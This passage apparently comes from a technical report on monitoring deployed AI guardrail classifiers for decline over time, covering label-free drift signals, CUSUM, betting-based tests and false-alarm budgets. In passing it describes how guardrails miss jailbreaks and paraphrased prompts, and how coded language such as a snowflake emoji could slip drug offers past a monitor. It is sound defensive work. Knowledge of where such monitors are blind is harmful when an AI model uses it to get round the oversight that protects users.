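It estimated this ratio by training a simple model to tell old embeddings from new ones. The model separated them perfectly for three of the four classifiers, all except DeBERTa. No old example resembled the new traffic, so every old example received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the correction did almost nothing.

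On paraphrased prompts, the correction raised the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the correct label from 17.5% to only 19%. For DeBERTa, the share rose from 39.5% to 78.5%. The failure with Llama Guard caused no error message, and a standard check, the *effective sample size*, could have made it look like a success. The effective sample size is highest when all weights are equal, and here it was 300 out of 300. An operator that uses this method should also log the share of examples at the minimum weight.

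Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights largely fixed the problem on real jailbreaks. Llama Guard's sets then contained the correct label 88.5% of the time, up from 55.5%, and ShieldGemma's did so 89.5% of the time, up from 69%. Leong did not measure whether this helped on the other kinds of prompt. The labelled examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful, which is a larger change than the method is designed for, so the results may be worse than an operator would see in practice.

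### Signals aimed at harmful content

If harmless traffic dominates the overall statistics, an obvious remedy is to watch harmful traffic separately. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a measure of overall text drift with several signals about toxic content, and updates the classifier if any of them crosses its threshold. Xin, Cai and colleagues tested the system on news-site comments, using those from 2017 as the new traffic, and on DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

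| Change from the reference | Needs human labels | News comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text drift | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share classified as toxic | No | −0.1 points | +16.5 points (alarm) |
| Share attacking an identity group | Yes | +3.3 points (alarm) | Not available |
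| Average identity-attack rating | Yes | +0.031 (alarm) | Not available |
| Share toxic but missed | Yes | +1.2 points (alarm) | +13.1 points (alarm) |

Overall drift stayed below its threshold of 0.30 both times, so the extra signals helped. On the news comments, however, only the signals that depend on human labels raised an alarm. The label-free signals may not have done so because there was little change to detect. The classifier caught 84.5% of toxic comments in the new traffic, close to the 85% that Xin and colleagues had set its threshold to catch. On DynaHate it caught only 71.1%, and three of the four label-free signals responded.

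These results depend heavily on the thresholds. With a threshold of 0.25, overall drift would also have raised an alarm on DynaHate but not on the news comments. Xin and colleagues report no test on unchanged traffic, so it is unclear how often false alarms would occur when any one of seven signals can trigger an alarm. The last signal in the table also rises when toxic comments become more common, even if the classifier catches the same fraction of them.

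An operator can apply the same idea without labels by tracking conversations on a risky subject separately. Suppose 2,000 conversations a day mention self-harm, and the guardrail's daily blocks among them fall from 60 to 40. A drop of 20 is easy to miss in a daily total of 1,089 blocks, which has a standard deviation of about 33. The self-harm count has a standard deviation of about 8, so the drop stands out there. The operator still can't tell from the drop whether the guardrail got worse or users made fewer harmful requests.

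### Two worlds with the same logs

Suppose 200 conversations a day contain a snowflake emoji, and the guardrail gives them low scores and lets them through. They could be chats about the weather, or they could be offers to sell drugs, with dealers using the emoji as a code. The text and scores would be the same either way. If the conversations are about the weather, the guardrail misses 10 of 100 violations, or 10%. If they are drug offers, it also misses those 200, for a total of 210 of 300, or 70%.

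The logs are identical in both worlds, so every label-free signal has the same value in each. Any estimate of the miss rate from these logs must also be the same, so it will be wrong by at least 30 percentage points in one of the worlds. More traffic or a better statistic would not help. A labeller who has heard about the code could tell the worlds apart, because that knowledge comes from outside the logs.

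*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on when an operator can work out a classifier's accuracy on new items without labels for them. Suppose the operator knows P<sub>old</sub>(*x*, *y*), the full distribution of old items and their labels, and P<sub>new</sub>(*x*), the full distribution of new items. With no restriction on the classifier, the operator can work out its accuracy on the new items only if these facts and the operator's assumptions about the change leave just one possibility for P<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given a new item. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy without labels works for every kind of shift.

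Two different assumptions can exactly account for the rise in daily blocks from 1,089 to 1,178, but they give very different estimates of how many violations there are. Under label shift, violations are more common but look the same as before. There would then be 200 violations a day, and the guardrail would catch 180, miss 20 and wrongly block 998 acceptable conversations. Under covariate shift, blocked conversations are as likely to be violations as before, so the guardrail would catch about 97 violations, miss 10 and wrongly block about 1,081 acceptable conversations.

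*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. It uses data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros. Only the first makes them more likely to leave. One method of estimating the model's performance assumes the users have changed, and another assumes the recording has. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

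| What really happened | Assume users changed | Assume recording changed | Assume nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users changed | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Database fault | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

When both had happened, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate of the three. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend adding checks to the data pipeline that record which step failed. A guardrail's operator can similarly log, for example, how many conversations its software cut short before scoring them.

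### What assumptions can buy

Estimates that rest on assumptions can still be useful. Garg and colleagues use a classifier's confidence to estimate its error rate on new data. They first use labelled old data to find a confidence threshold where the share of items below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new items below that threshold is their estimate of the new error rate. On a range of image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

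It fails when a guardrail classifier is confidently wrong, as with the snowflake messages. It also estimates overall accuracy, which for a guardrail means adherence, and adherence hardly reflects misses.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues instead train a second model to predict where the first makes large errors. They raise an alarm when the share of inputs that the second model flags rises significantly. Their proof that false alarms stay rare mainly assumes that the second model's mistaken flags don't become more common than they were on the labelled data. This assumption could fail if a new group of harmless users brings unusual topics, and nobody can check it without labels.

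The proof also doesn't guarantee that the method will detect real problems. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income using one state's 2014 US census data, then applied them to other states and later years. The method caught 48% of the shifts that increased the models' errors, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. In this test, an alarm was therefore strong evidence of harm, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that errors hadn't increased.

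### Deciding what people should label

Label-free signals are most useful for deciding which conversations to label. After an alarm, the operator can train a model to distinguish recent conversations from old ones, then have people label the conversations it most confidently identifies as recent. Rabanser and colleagues used this method on images to judge whether shifts were harmful, and needed labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the sample.

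In the running example, the method should pick out many of the students' 5,000 conversations. If people label a random 300 from that group and find no misses, the rule of three puts the share of misses below 1%, or fewer than 50 a day. This rules out a disaster among the students but not a slow decline, so the group should stay in the audit sample for several weeks, weighted by its size. Conversations on which two classifiers disagree can form another group.

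The operator should keep labelling random conversations even when no signal shows a change. If the snowflake messages were already common during the reference period, they would never set off an alarm, but people labelling a random sample would come across one in about every 500 conversations.

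## Testing whether a change is real

In the running example, people label 100 conversations each day from the band, which is the 500 passed conversations that scored just below the threshold. The band rate is the share of the band that are misses, and it was 2% at approval. If the labellers find 5 misses one day instead of the usual 2, the guardrail may have become worse, or the sample may contain more misses by chance.

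### Why a daily significance test keeps raising false alarms

An ordinary significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme. If that is less than about 5% of the time, the result is usually treated as evidence of a real change. With a band rate of 2%, 100 labels a day will contain 5 or more misses on 5.1% of days, so an operator who treats 5 misses as an alarm will get a false alarm about every 20 days. The chance of at least one false alarm is 79% in the first 30 days and close to 100% over a year.

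Pooling all the labels since launch doesn't prevent false alarms, because the operator would still recalculate the test every day, and each recalculation gives random fluctuations another chance to cross the alarm threshold. If the checks go on forever, the result is certain to cross it eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with simulated yes/no data. An ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time met that target at any single sample size chosen in advance. But when they recalculated it as each new item arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

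The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among all the checks. If the share for day *i* is proportional to 1/*i*², the shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. But the later checks become very strict. On day 365, the operator would need 13 misses among 100 labels to raise an alarm. If recall had fallen to 60% and the band rate had risen to 8%, a check that strict would raise an alarm only about once in 18 days.

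### CUSUM, step by step

A better method carries evidence over from one label to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score *S*, which starts at 0 and changes with every label:

*S* = max(0, *S* + log-likelihood ratio), with an alarm when *S* ≥ *h*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the label if the guardrail has become worse, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. In the example, the operator wants to detect a rise in the band rate from 2% to 8%. A miss is four times as likely after the rise, so it adds ln(0.08/0.02), or 1.386, to the score. A conversation that is not a miss is slightly less likely after the rise, so it adds ln(0.92/0.98), or −0.063.

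Twenty-two clean labels in a row cancel one miss. At a band rate of 2%, misses are 50 labels apart on average, so the score has usually returned to 0 before the next one. At 8%, they are 12 or 13 labels apart on average, and the score climbs. Suppose the first label of the day is a miss and so is every eleventh label after it. The score passes 5 at the sixth miss (label 56) and 8 at the tenth (label 100).

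The zero in the formula keeps the score from falling below 0 during a long run of good labels, so later misses don't first have to cancel out that run. It also helps with diagnosis, because the last time the score was 0 is an estimate of when the change began.

The height of *h* determines how often false alarms occur and how long real changes go undetected. Both depend on the average change in the score per label. Before the rise, this is *m*<sub>0</sub> = 0.02 × 1.386 − 0.98 × 0.063, or −0.0342. After the rise, it is *m*<sub>1</sub> = 0.08 × 1.386 − 0.92 × 0.063, or 0.0528. Two standard approximations then give the results in labels:

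time between false alarms = (e<sup>*h*</sup> − *h* − 1) / |*m*<sub>0</sub>|

detection delay = (*h* − 1 + e<sup>−*h*</sup>) / *m*<sub>1</sub>

At 100 labels a day, they give these values:

| *h* | Time between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 days | 0.8 days |
| 8 | 2.4 years | 1.3 days |
| 10 | about 18 years | 1.7 days |

As the alarm threshold *h* rises, the time between false alarms grows exponentially, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only linearly. Raising *h* enough to go from one false alarm every six weeks to one every 18 years adds less than a day to the delay. The right setting depends on how much harm false alarms and late detection would do. With *h* = 8, the guardrail would let through about 40 extra violations before the alarm, provided people label each day's sample on the same day.

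The approximations assume that the score lands exactly on *h*, but the miss that triggers an alarm usually carries it past. For normally distributed measurements, *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) uses a standard correction that adds 1.166 standard deviations to the threshold before calculating the two times. A similar correction for the yes/no labels here would make false alarms about 60% further apart than in the table and the delays about a tenth of a day longer. The figures below don't include it.

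### What makes CUSUM hard to beat

Page designed CUSUM by intuition, before anyone had proved it optimal. In 1971 Gary Lorden defined the best method as the one with the shortest worst-case expected delay in detecting a change, among all methods with at least a given average time between false alarms. He proved that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to this minimum approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that Moustakides later proved CUSUM exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

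The worst case covers both when the change happens and what the data looked like just before it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this a pessimistic measure in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when the score is 0, which is also what the delay formula assumes. If the score is already above 0, the alarm comes sooner.

Xie and colleagues also give a lower limit on the delay of any method. When false alarms are rare, the delay is at least about the logarithm of the time between them, divided by a measure of how different the data look before and after the change. In the example, this measure is *m*<sub>1</sub>, so each doubling of the time between false alarms raises the limit by about ln 2 / 0.0528, or 13 labels. Once a method reaches this limit, an operator who wants faster detection needs more labels per day or a sample that contains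 more of the misses.

These proofs assume that the operator knows the rates before and after the change and that the labels are independent of each other, but neither assumption quite holds for a guardrail.

### When the rise is smaller than expected

Suppose the band rate rises only to 4%. With increments designed for 8%, the score tends to climb only when the band rate exceeds about 4.4%, so at 4% it still falls slightly on average (by 0.005 per label). An alarm then depends on a chance cluster of misses and takes about 11 days at *h* = 8.

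The operator could design the test for a rise to 4% instead. Each miss would then add 0.693, each clean label would subtract 0.021, and a threshold of 6.3 would keep the same time between false alarms. The table compares both versions with a simple rule that raises an alarm on any day with 8 or more misses.

| | CUSUM designed for 8% | CUSUM designed for 4% | 8 or more misses in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
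| Time between false alarms | 2.4 years | 2.4 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Delay after a rise to 4% | 11 days | 7 days | 21 days |
| Delay after a rise to 8% | 1.3 days | 1.7 days | 1.8 days |

A test designed for the smaller rise detects a small rise four days sooner than one designed for the larger rise, and detects a large rise less than half a day later. An operator who is unsure how large the rise will be should therefore design for the smallest rise worth acting on. The daily rule does worst because it uses only the current day's labels. Reynolds and Stoumbos reported the same pattern in 1999 for factory inspection, where a CUSUM on individual yes/no results detected changes substantially faster than a test on grouped samples.

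### When the normal rate is wrong

An error in the estimated normal rate matters more. A four-week reference period would give the operator 2,800 band labels. If 56 of them were misses, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% range of about 1.5% to 2.6%. If the true band rate were 2.5%, CUSUM with *h* = 8 would raise an alarm about every six months instead of every 2.4 years, and at 3% it would raise one about every 53 days, even though nothing had changed since approval.

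*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a test that doesn't require the normal miss rate. After each new label, the test counts the misses before and after every point at which the rate could have changed. It uses Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely such an uneven split would be if the rate had stayed the same, and raises an alarm if the most uneven split is unlikely enough. In simulations, it performed comparably to a CUSUM that was given the miss rates before and after the change.

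The thresholds come from simulations with an event rate of 50%, which makes the test conservative when events are rare. Ross and colleagues designed one version to average 500 observations between false alarms, but at a rate of 1% it averaged about 1,000. The test also needs a stretch of normal traffic before the change to compare the bad labels with.

The normal rate may also vary over the week. Suppose the band rate is 1.5% on weekdays and 3.25% at weekends, which averages 2%. A CUSUM with a single baseline would tend to produce most of its false alarms at weekends. The operator can instead calculate each label's increment from that day's normal rate. If the aim is still to detect a fourfold rise, a miss adds 1.386 on any day, but a clean label subtracts 0.047 on a weekday and 0.106 at a weekend.

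Updating the baseline every month would also account for seasonal changes, but it would hide a slow decline. If the band rate rose by 0.2 percentage points a month, each month would look much like the last, even though the rate would double in ten months. The operator should keep comparing with the original reference period, and replace it only after confirming with labels that the guardrail still meets its limits.

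The remaining assumption is that the sampled conversations are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model's interactions are connected, because users react to earlier answers and their feedback shapes later ones. One user who keeps rephrasing the same forbidden request could put several misses into a single day's sample. At *h* = 5, four misses in quick succession are enough to trigger an alarm. Sampling at most one conversation per user per day would remove most of these clusters, though the labeled sample would then represent users more than conversations.

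### Betting against the guardrail

Some tests stay valid however often the operator looks at them and whenever the operator decides to stop. Statisticians call them anytime-valid. Many of them work like a bet, as Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is above a limit *c*. After each label, the wealth changes as follows:

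new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ* · (*z* − *c*))

Here *z* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The gambler may change *λ* between bets but must set it before seeing the next label.

The running example allows a miss rate of at most 15%, or 15 of the 100 daily violations. If all of these misses are in the band, the band rate is 15/500, so *c* is 3%. A bet of *λ* = 1.72 is best if the true band rate is 8%. With this bet, each miss multiplies the wealth by 2.67, and each clean label reduces it by 5%.

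If the band rate is at or below 3%, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the expected wealth never rises above 1. If many gamblers played this game, each stopping on reaching 20, and more than 1 in 20 of them got there, their average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, by which the chance of ever reaching 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 can check after every label, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

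If the band rate is 8% from the first day, the wealth reaches 20 after about 100 labels, or one day. The test assumes only that the normal rate stays at or below 3% at each step, so a weekly cycle between 1.5% and 2.9% would not increase the chance of a false alarm.

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever raising one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no method can guarantee both a finite average and some chance of never raising a false alarm, because a finite average means a false alarm is certain to come eventually. They add that an average can hide early false alarms. With CUSUM at *h* = 8, the average is 2.4 years, but the chance of a false alarm in the first year is still about one in three. An operator that responds to alarms by sending staff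 to investigate can tolerate an occasional false one. If an alarm automatically shuts down a product, limiting the chance of ever raising a false one may be worth a longer delay in detecting real changes.

### Comparing current errors with the original errors

The same idea gives the operator a running estimate of the error rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time at one sample size fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each label, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can build one by running a separate bet against every possible rate and keeping the rates for which the gambler has never reached 20. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they must remain valid whenever the operator looks.

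Podkopaev and Ramdas use these bounds to decide when a model has become meaningfully worse. Their rule raises an alarm when

*L*<sub>*t*</sub> > *U*<sub>0</sub> + *ε*

*L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the lower bound on the current error rate after *t* labels, *U*<sub>0</sub> is the upper bound on the original error rate, and *ε* is the increase the operator will tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the chances that each bound is wrong. In the running example, *U*<sub>0</sub> would be about 2.6%, based on the 2,800 labels from the reference period. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm would be raised once the operator could be confident that the error rate in the band was above 3.6%.

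Unlike CUSUM, this rule accounts for uncertainty in the original rate. It also ignores harmless changes, which many of the label-free monitors cannot do. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a classifier for handwritten digits after distorting the images in several ways, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered an alarm, although a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion. In a second test, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

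The main practical obstacle is getting enough labels. Zhang and colleagues adapted the rule for operators who have few human labels but can also label items with a model. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, replaces the ordinary error estimate with the prediction-powered one and keeps the same limit on false alarms. Poor model labels delay the alarm, but the limit still holds because the human labels correct for the model's mistakes.

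Zhang and colleagues presented prediction-powered monitoring at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and tested it on a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 labelled only by another model. From step 200, the researchers mixed in harder questions that the small model could not answer. The average error since the start crossed the allowed limit at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm around step 500, and the version that used only correct labels did so around step 530.

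The extra labels cut the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. A better labelling model helped more. In a version of the method that adjusts how much it relies on the model's labels, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest model tested and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. All these delays would have been longer with a strict limit on false alarms, because the default setting allowed a 25% chance of ever raising one.

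In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the average error crossed the limit at step 600. The alarms came at around step 760 with both kinds of label and step 800 with correct labels only. A method that used no correct labels never raised an alarm.

A guardrail's operator can probably expect a smaller gain than in the language-model test, because adding the LLM judge's labels reduced the standard error in the band by only about a tenth. That reduction is still worthwhile if the judge already runs on the traffic for other reasons.

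### Why a long good record slows the alarm

In the language-model test, the average error crossed the limit 80 steps after the harder questions arrived. This part of the delay came from monitoring the average error since the start, not from any statistical method. The 200 earlier good steps outweighed the first bad ones. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting declines instead of brief ones.

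The effect becomes severe when a guardrail runs for years. Suppose the band rate is 2% for 100 days and then jumps to 8%. The average since launch takes another 20 days to pass the 3% limit. If the rate jumps after a year at 2%, the average takes 73 days. The alarm comes later still, because the lower bound has to pass the limit too.

A gambler who keeps betting the same share of wealth does even worse. At a band rate of 2%, the bet described above loses money on average, and wealth typically shrinks to about 1 divided by a 140-digit number after 100 days. Once the band rate jumps to 8%, it takes about 108 days to win back the losses and one more day to reach 20. Smaller bets would lose less before the change but also win less after it.

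The remedy is to restart the test. CUSUM does this automatically because its score never falls below 0. The simplest way to restart a bet is to begin a new one every month with fresh wealth. But each new bet has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the operator would get up to one false alarm every 20 months on average.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas describe a way to restart the bet every day while keeping the overall 5% limit. The gambler divides the original wealth of 1 among all future days, for example by staking 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) on day *k*. That gives 1/2 for the first day, 1/6 for the second, and a total of 1 over all days. Each day's stake starts a new bet that uses only data from that day onward, and the operator raises an alarm when the combined wealth of all the bets reaches 20.

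In the example, the bet that starts on day 101 has a stake of about 1/10,300, so it has to grow roughly 206,000-fold. This takes only about four days because wealth grows exponentially after the change. The single bet that started on day 1 would take 109 days. If the change comes after 1,000 good days, the restarted bets take less than six days and the single bet takes about three years.

An operator who prefers a guarantee on the average time between false alarms can start every new bet with a full stake of 1. If the alarm is set to go off when the combined wealth reaches 870, false alarms will be at least 870 days apart on average. Detecting a jump to 8% takes about 2.3 days, one day longer than with CUSUM at *h* = 8, but the guarantee holds for any band rate up to 3%, a rate at which CUSUM would raise a false alarm every 53 days.

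### Restarts without a known baseline

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas developed these restarts for *conformal martingales*, which are bets on ranks. The monitor ranks each new item's score among all the earlier scores. If nothing has changed, the new item is equally likely to have any rank. If scores have started to rise, high ranks become more common, and bets on high ranks make money. The method doesn't require knowing what the scores looked like before the change or will look like afterwards.

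Earlier versions used a single bet from the start, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay in detecting a change can then grow in proportion to the length of the good period before it. With restarts, the delay grows only with the logarithm of that length. They confirmed this in a simulation where the average of the data jumped by 1.2 standard deviations. When the change came latest, the restarted method detected it about 350 times as fast as the older one. In a separate check of 1,000 runs, each with 20,000 items and no change, both methods stayed below their 5% limit on false alarms.

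For a guardrail, the ranks could come from classifier scores, which need no labels. But Podkopaev and Ramdas object that conformal martingales, like other label-free signals, raise an alarm at any change in the data, whether or not it is harmful, so the students' 5,000 acceptable conversations a day would trigger an alarm.

### Choosing a test

Outside the band, labellers may go months without finding a miss, so it is easier to record the number of clean labels between misses. A CUSUM on these gaps is mathematically equivalent to one on individual labels. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* (Bourke, 2018) provides methods for designing one for miss rates as low as 1 in 10,000. At 100 labels a day, however, that rate produces about one miss every 100 days, which is too little evidence for any test to detect a modest rise within weeks.

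| Situation | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt rise from a known rate | CUSUM, designed for the smallest rise worth acting on | A wrong baseline causes many false alarms |
| Abrupt rise from an unknown rate | The test by Ross and colleagues | Cautious when misses are rare, and needs normal traffic before the change |
| Gradual rise | CUSUM designed for a small rise, with a fixed reference period | Slightly slower on large rises |
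| Seasonal variation | CUSUM with a baseline for each part of the cycle, or restarted bets against a limit above the seasonal peak | The first needs reference data from a full cycle, and the second misses rises that stay below the limit |
| Few human labels, but a good LLM judge | Prediction-powered monitoring | Small gain when misses are rare, and slow after a long good record |
| Very rare misses | CUSUM on the gaps between misses | May take months |
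| No labels yet | Restarted conformal martingale on classifier scores | Also reacts to harmless changes |

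## Balancing false alarms against late detection

Raising the threshold *h* of a CUSUM monitor gives staff fewer false alarms to investigate but lets real faults run for longer. An operator can compare settings by adding up both costs over a year:

yearly cost = (false alarms × cost of each) + (real changes × days of delay × harm per day)

In the running example, raising *h* from 5 to 8 cuts false alarms from about 9 a year to 0.4, but delays detection of a fall in recall from 90% to 60% by about 0.6 days. The guardrail misses 30 more violations a day after such a fall, so the delay lets through about 17 more violations each time.

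Suppose a false alarm takes two engineers a day and costs $2,000, recall falls like this twice a year, and each missed violation causes $100 of harm. These figures are invented.

| *h* | False alarms a year | Their cost | Extra misses before detection, per year | Their cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8 | $17,500 | 46 | $4,600 | $22,100 |
| 8 | 0.4 | $800 | 80 | $8,000 | $8,800 |
| 10 | 0.06 | $100 | 102 | $10,200 | $10,300 |

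The threshold that best balances false alarms against late detection is about 7.7. Operators can rarely estimate the harm from a missed violation exactly, but a rough estimate is enough, because doubling the harm per miss lowers the best threshold by only 0.7, and multiplying the harm by ten lowers it by 2.3.

### When a lower threshold is better

If each miss did $1,000 of harm instead of $100, *h* = 5 would cost about $63,000 a year and *h* = 8 about $80,000. The two settings cost the same when a miss does about $490 of harm.

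For a clause that forbids help with biological weapons, a single miss could be catastrophic. If the expected harm were $1 million per miss, raising *h* from 5 to 8 would save $17,000 a year in investigations but add $34 million in harm. The operator should therefore investigate every confirmed miss instead of waiting for evidence to accumulate. This is practical only if such misses are rare, so the clause needs its own monitor, separate from those for clauses on insults or spam. Hospital staff seem to accept the same trade-off. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said, "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

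More labels also speed up detection. If people label 200 conversations a day from the band instead of 100, the operator can raise *h* to 8.7, keep the same 2.4 years between false alarms, and cut the delay from 1.3 days to 0.7. The extra labelling takes under two hours a day.

### How many monitors multiply false alarms

Operators usually track many quantities at once, such as the block rate for each clause and language. An operator that tests 50 metrics every day at the 1% level will get a false alarm every two days on average. Fifty independent CUSUM monitors that each raise a false alarm every 2.4 years will together raise one about every 17 days, which would cost $42,000 a year in the example.

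With a Bonferroni correction, each of the 50 metrics is tested at the 0.02% significance level. The whole set raises a false alarm about every 100 days, but each test becomes less sensitive. Suppose a real fault raises one metric by three standard deviations. At the 1% level, the alarm threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above normal, and a daily test detects the fault 75% of the time. At 0.02%, the threshold is 3.54 standard deviations and the test detects it 29% of the time, so the average detection time grows from 1.3 days to 3.4.

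The correction adds less delay with CUSUM. Raising *h* from 8 to 11.9 on all 50 monitors brings the combined time between false alarms back to 2.4 years, and adds 0.7 days of delay, or 22 misses. But this assumes that each monitor has its own 100 labels a day.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, for example when each day's test uses the past week's data. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) proposes limiting the chance of at least one false alarm within any moving window, such as 14 days. The method simulates many windows in which nothing changes, records the most extreme test result in each, and sets the alarm threshold so that only the permitted share of windows would cross it. The table shows the paper's results for one measurement, a limit of 20% per 14 days, and a real shift of one standard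 deviation. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict than Bonferroni and is exact for independent tests.

| Method | Windows with a false alarm | Real shifts detected within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (5% level each day) | 31% | 64% |
| Moving window | 22% | 57% |
| Šidák | 12% | 47% |
| Bonferroni | 11% | 45% |

The moving-window method detects more shifts by using up the permitted false alarms. A limit of 20% per 14 days means a false alarm about every two months, which a manager can easily compare with the staff available. The results for seven-day windows are harder to interpret because, with a 10% limit, the method had fewer false alarms than the uncorrected test and also detected more shifts, which a different threshold alone cannot explain. Martin and colleagues also caution that gradual changes may break the method's assumption that data stay stable when nothing is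 wrong.

### Monitors with too little data

Small samples can cause more false alarms than running many monitors. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles with a standard dataset about people's incomes. Each day, five detectors compared a random batch with the reference data. Nothing had changed, so every alarm was false. The detectors were PSI, KS, MMD, LSDD, which directly estimates the difference between two distributions, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new items from old. The table gives the average number of days, out of 30, with a false alarm.

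| Items per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI was almost useless for batches of fewer than about 200 items. With ten score bands, random variation alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the batch size. For 50 items that is 0.18, just under Singh's alarm threshold of 0.2, and any of the data's 14 columns could cross it. An operator that computes PSI for a rare language or a single clause should therefore pool several days of traffic.

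The other detectors' low counts are less reassuring, because a test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days and KS raised at most 0.4. Something in the setup may have made it raise fewer alarms than it normally would. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it. Live traffic also varies more than random draws from one dataset, and in Leong's test this kind of variation raised one monitor's false-alarm rate 5.4-fold.

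### What risk control guarantees

Some monitors raise alarms about single conversations instead of trends. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study one that scores a model's output as the model produces it and raises an alarm when the score drops below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator collects *n* conversations that people have labelled safe, and chooses the most sensitive setting for which

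(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. If *ε* is 1%, the threshold may cause at most 9 false alarms on a set of 999 safe conversations.

This procedure, called risk control, guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average over all the sets of conversations the operator might have collected. An unlucky set can still produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate is above the limit. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. With an exact 95% bound, it would allow 4 false alarms among the 999, so the monitor would catch fewer violations. The operator can instead use unsafe conversations to limit the miss rate, but must then accept the resulting number of false alarms.

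Like the guarantee of the conformal method that Leong tested, both guarantees hold only if live traffic resembles the labelled conversations, and it often doesn't once a guardrail has gone stale. Risk control is therefore a good way to choose a threshold at launch, but the operator still needs audit samples to check whether the limit holds later.

A limit on false alarms also doesn't make a weak classifier better. A monitor based on Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a set where testers attacked a model. On another dataset, a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all the unsafe conversations. In the running example, a 1% limit would still allow 999 false alarms a day, far too many to send to people.

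### Evidence of alarm fatigue

The cost formula assumes that staff respond to the tenth false alarm as well as they did to the first. Hospitals are a good place to test this because their monitors sound often. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 patient-monitor alarms over 31 days in one intensive care unit, and staff acted on 5% of them.

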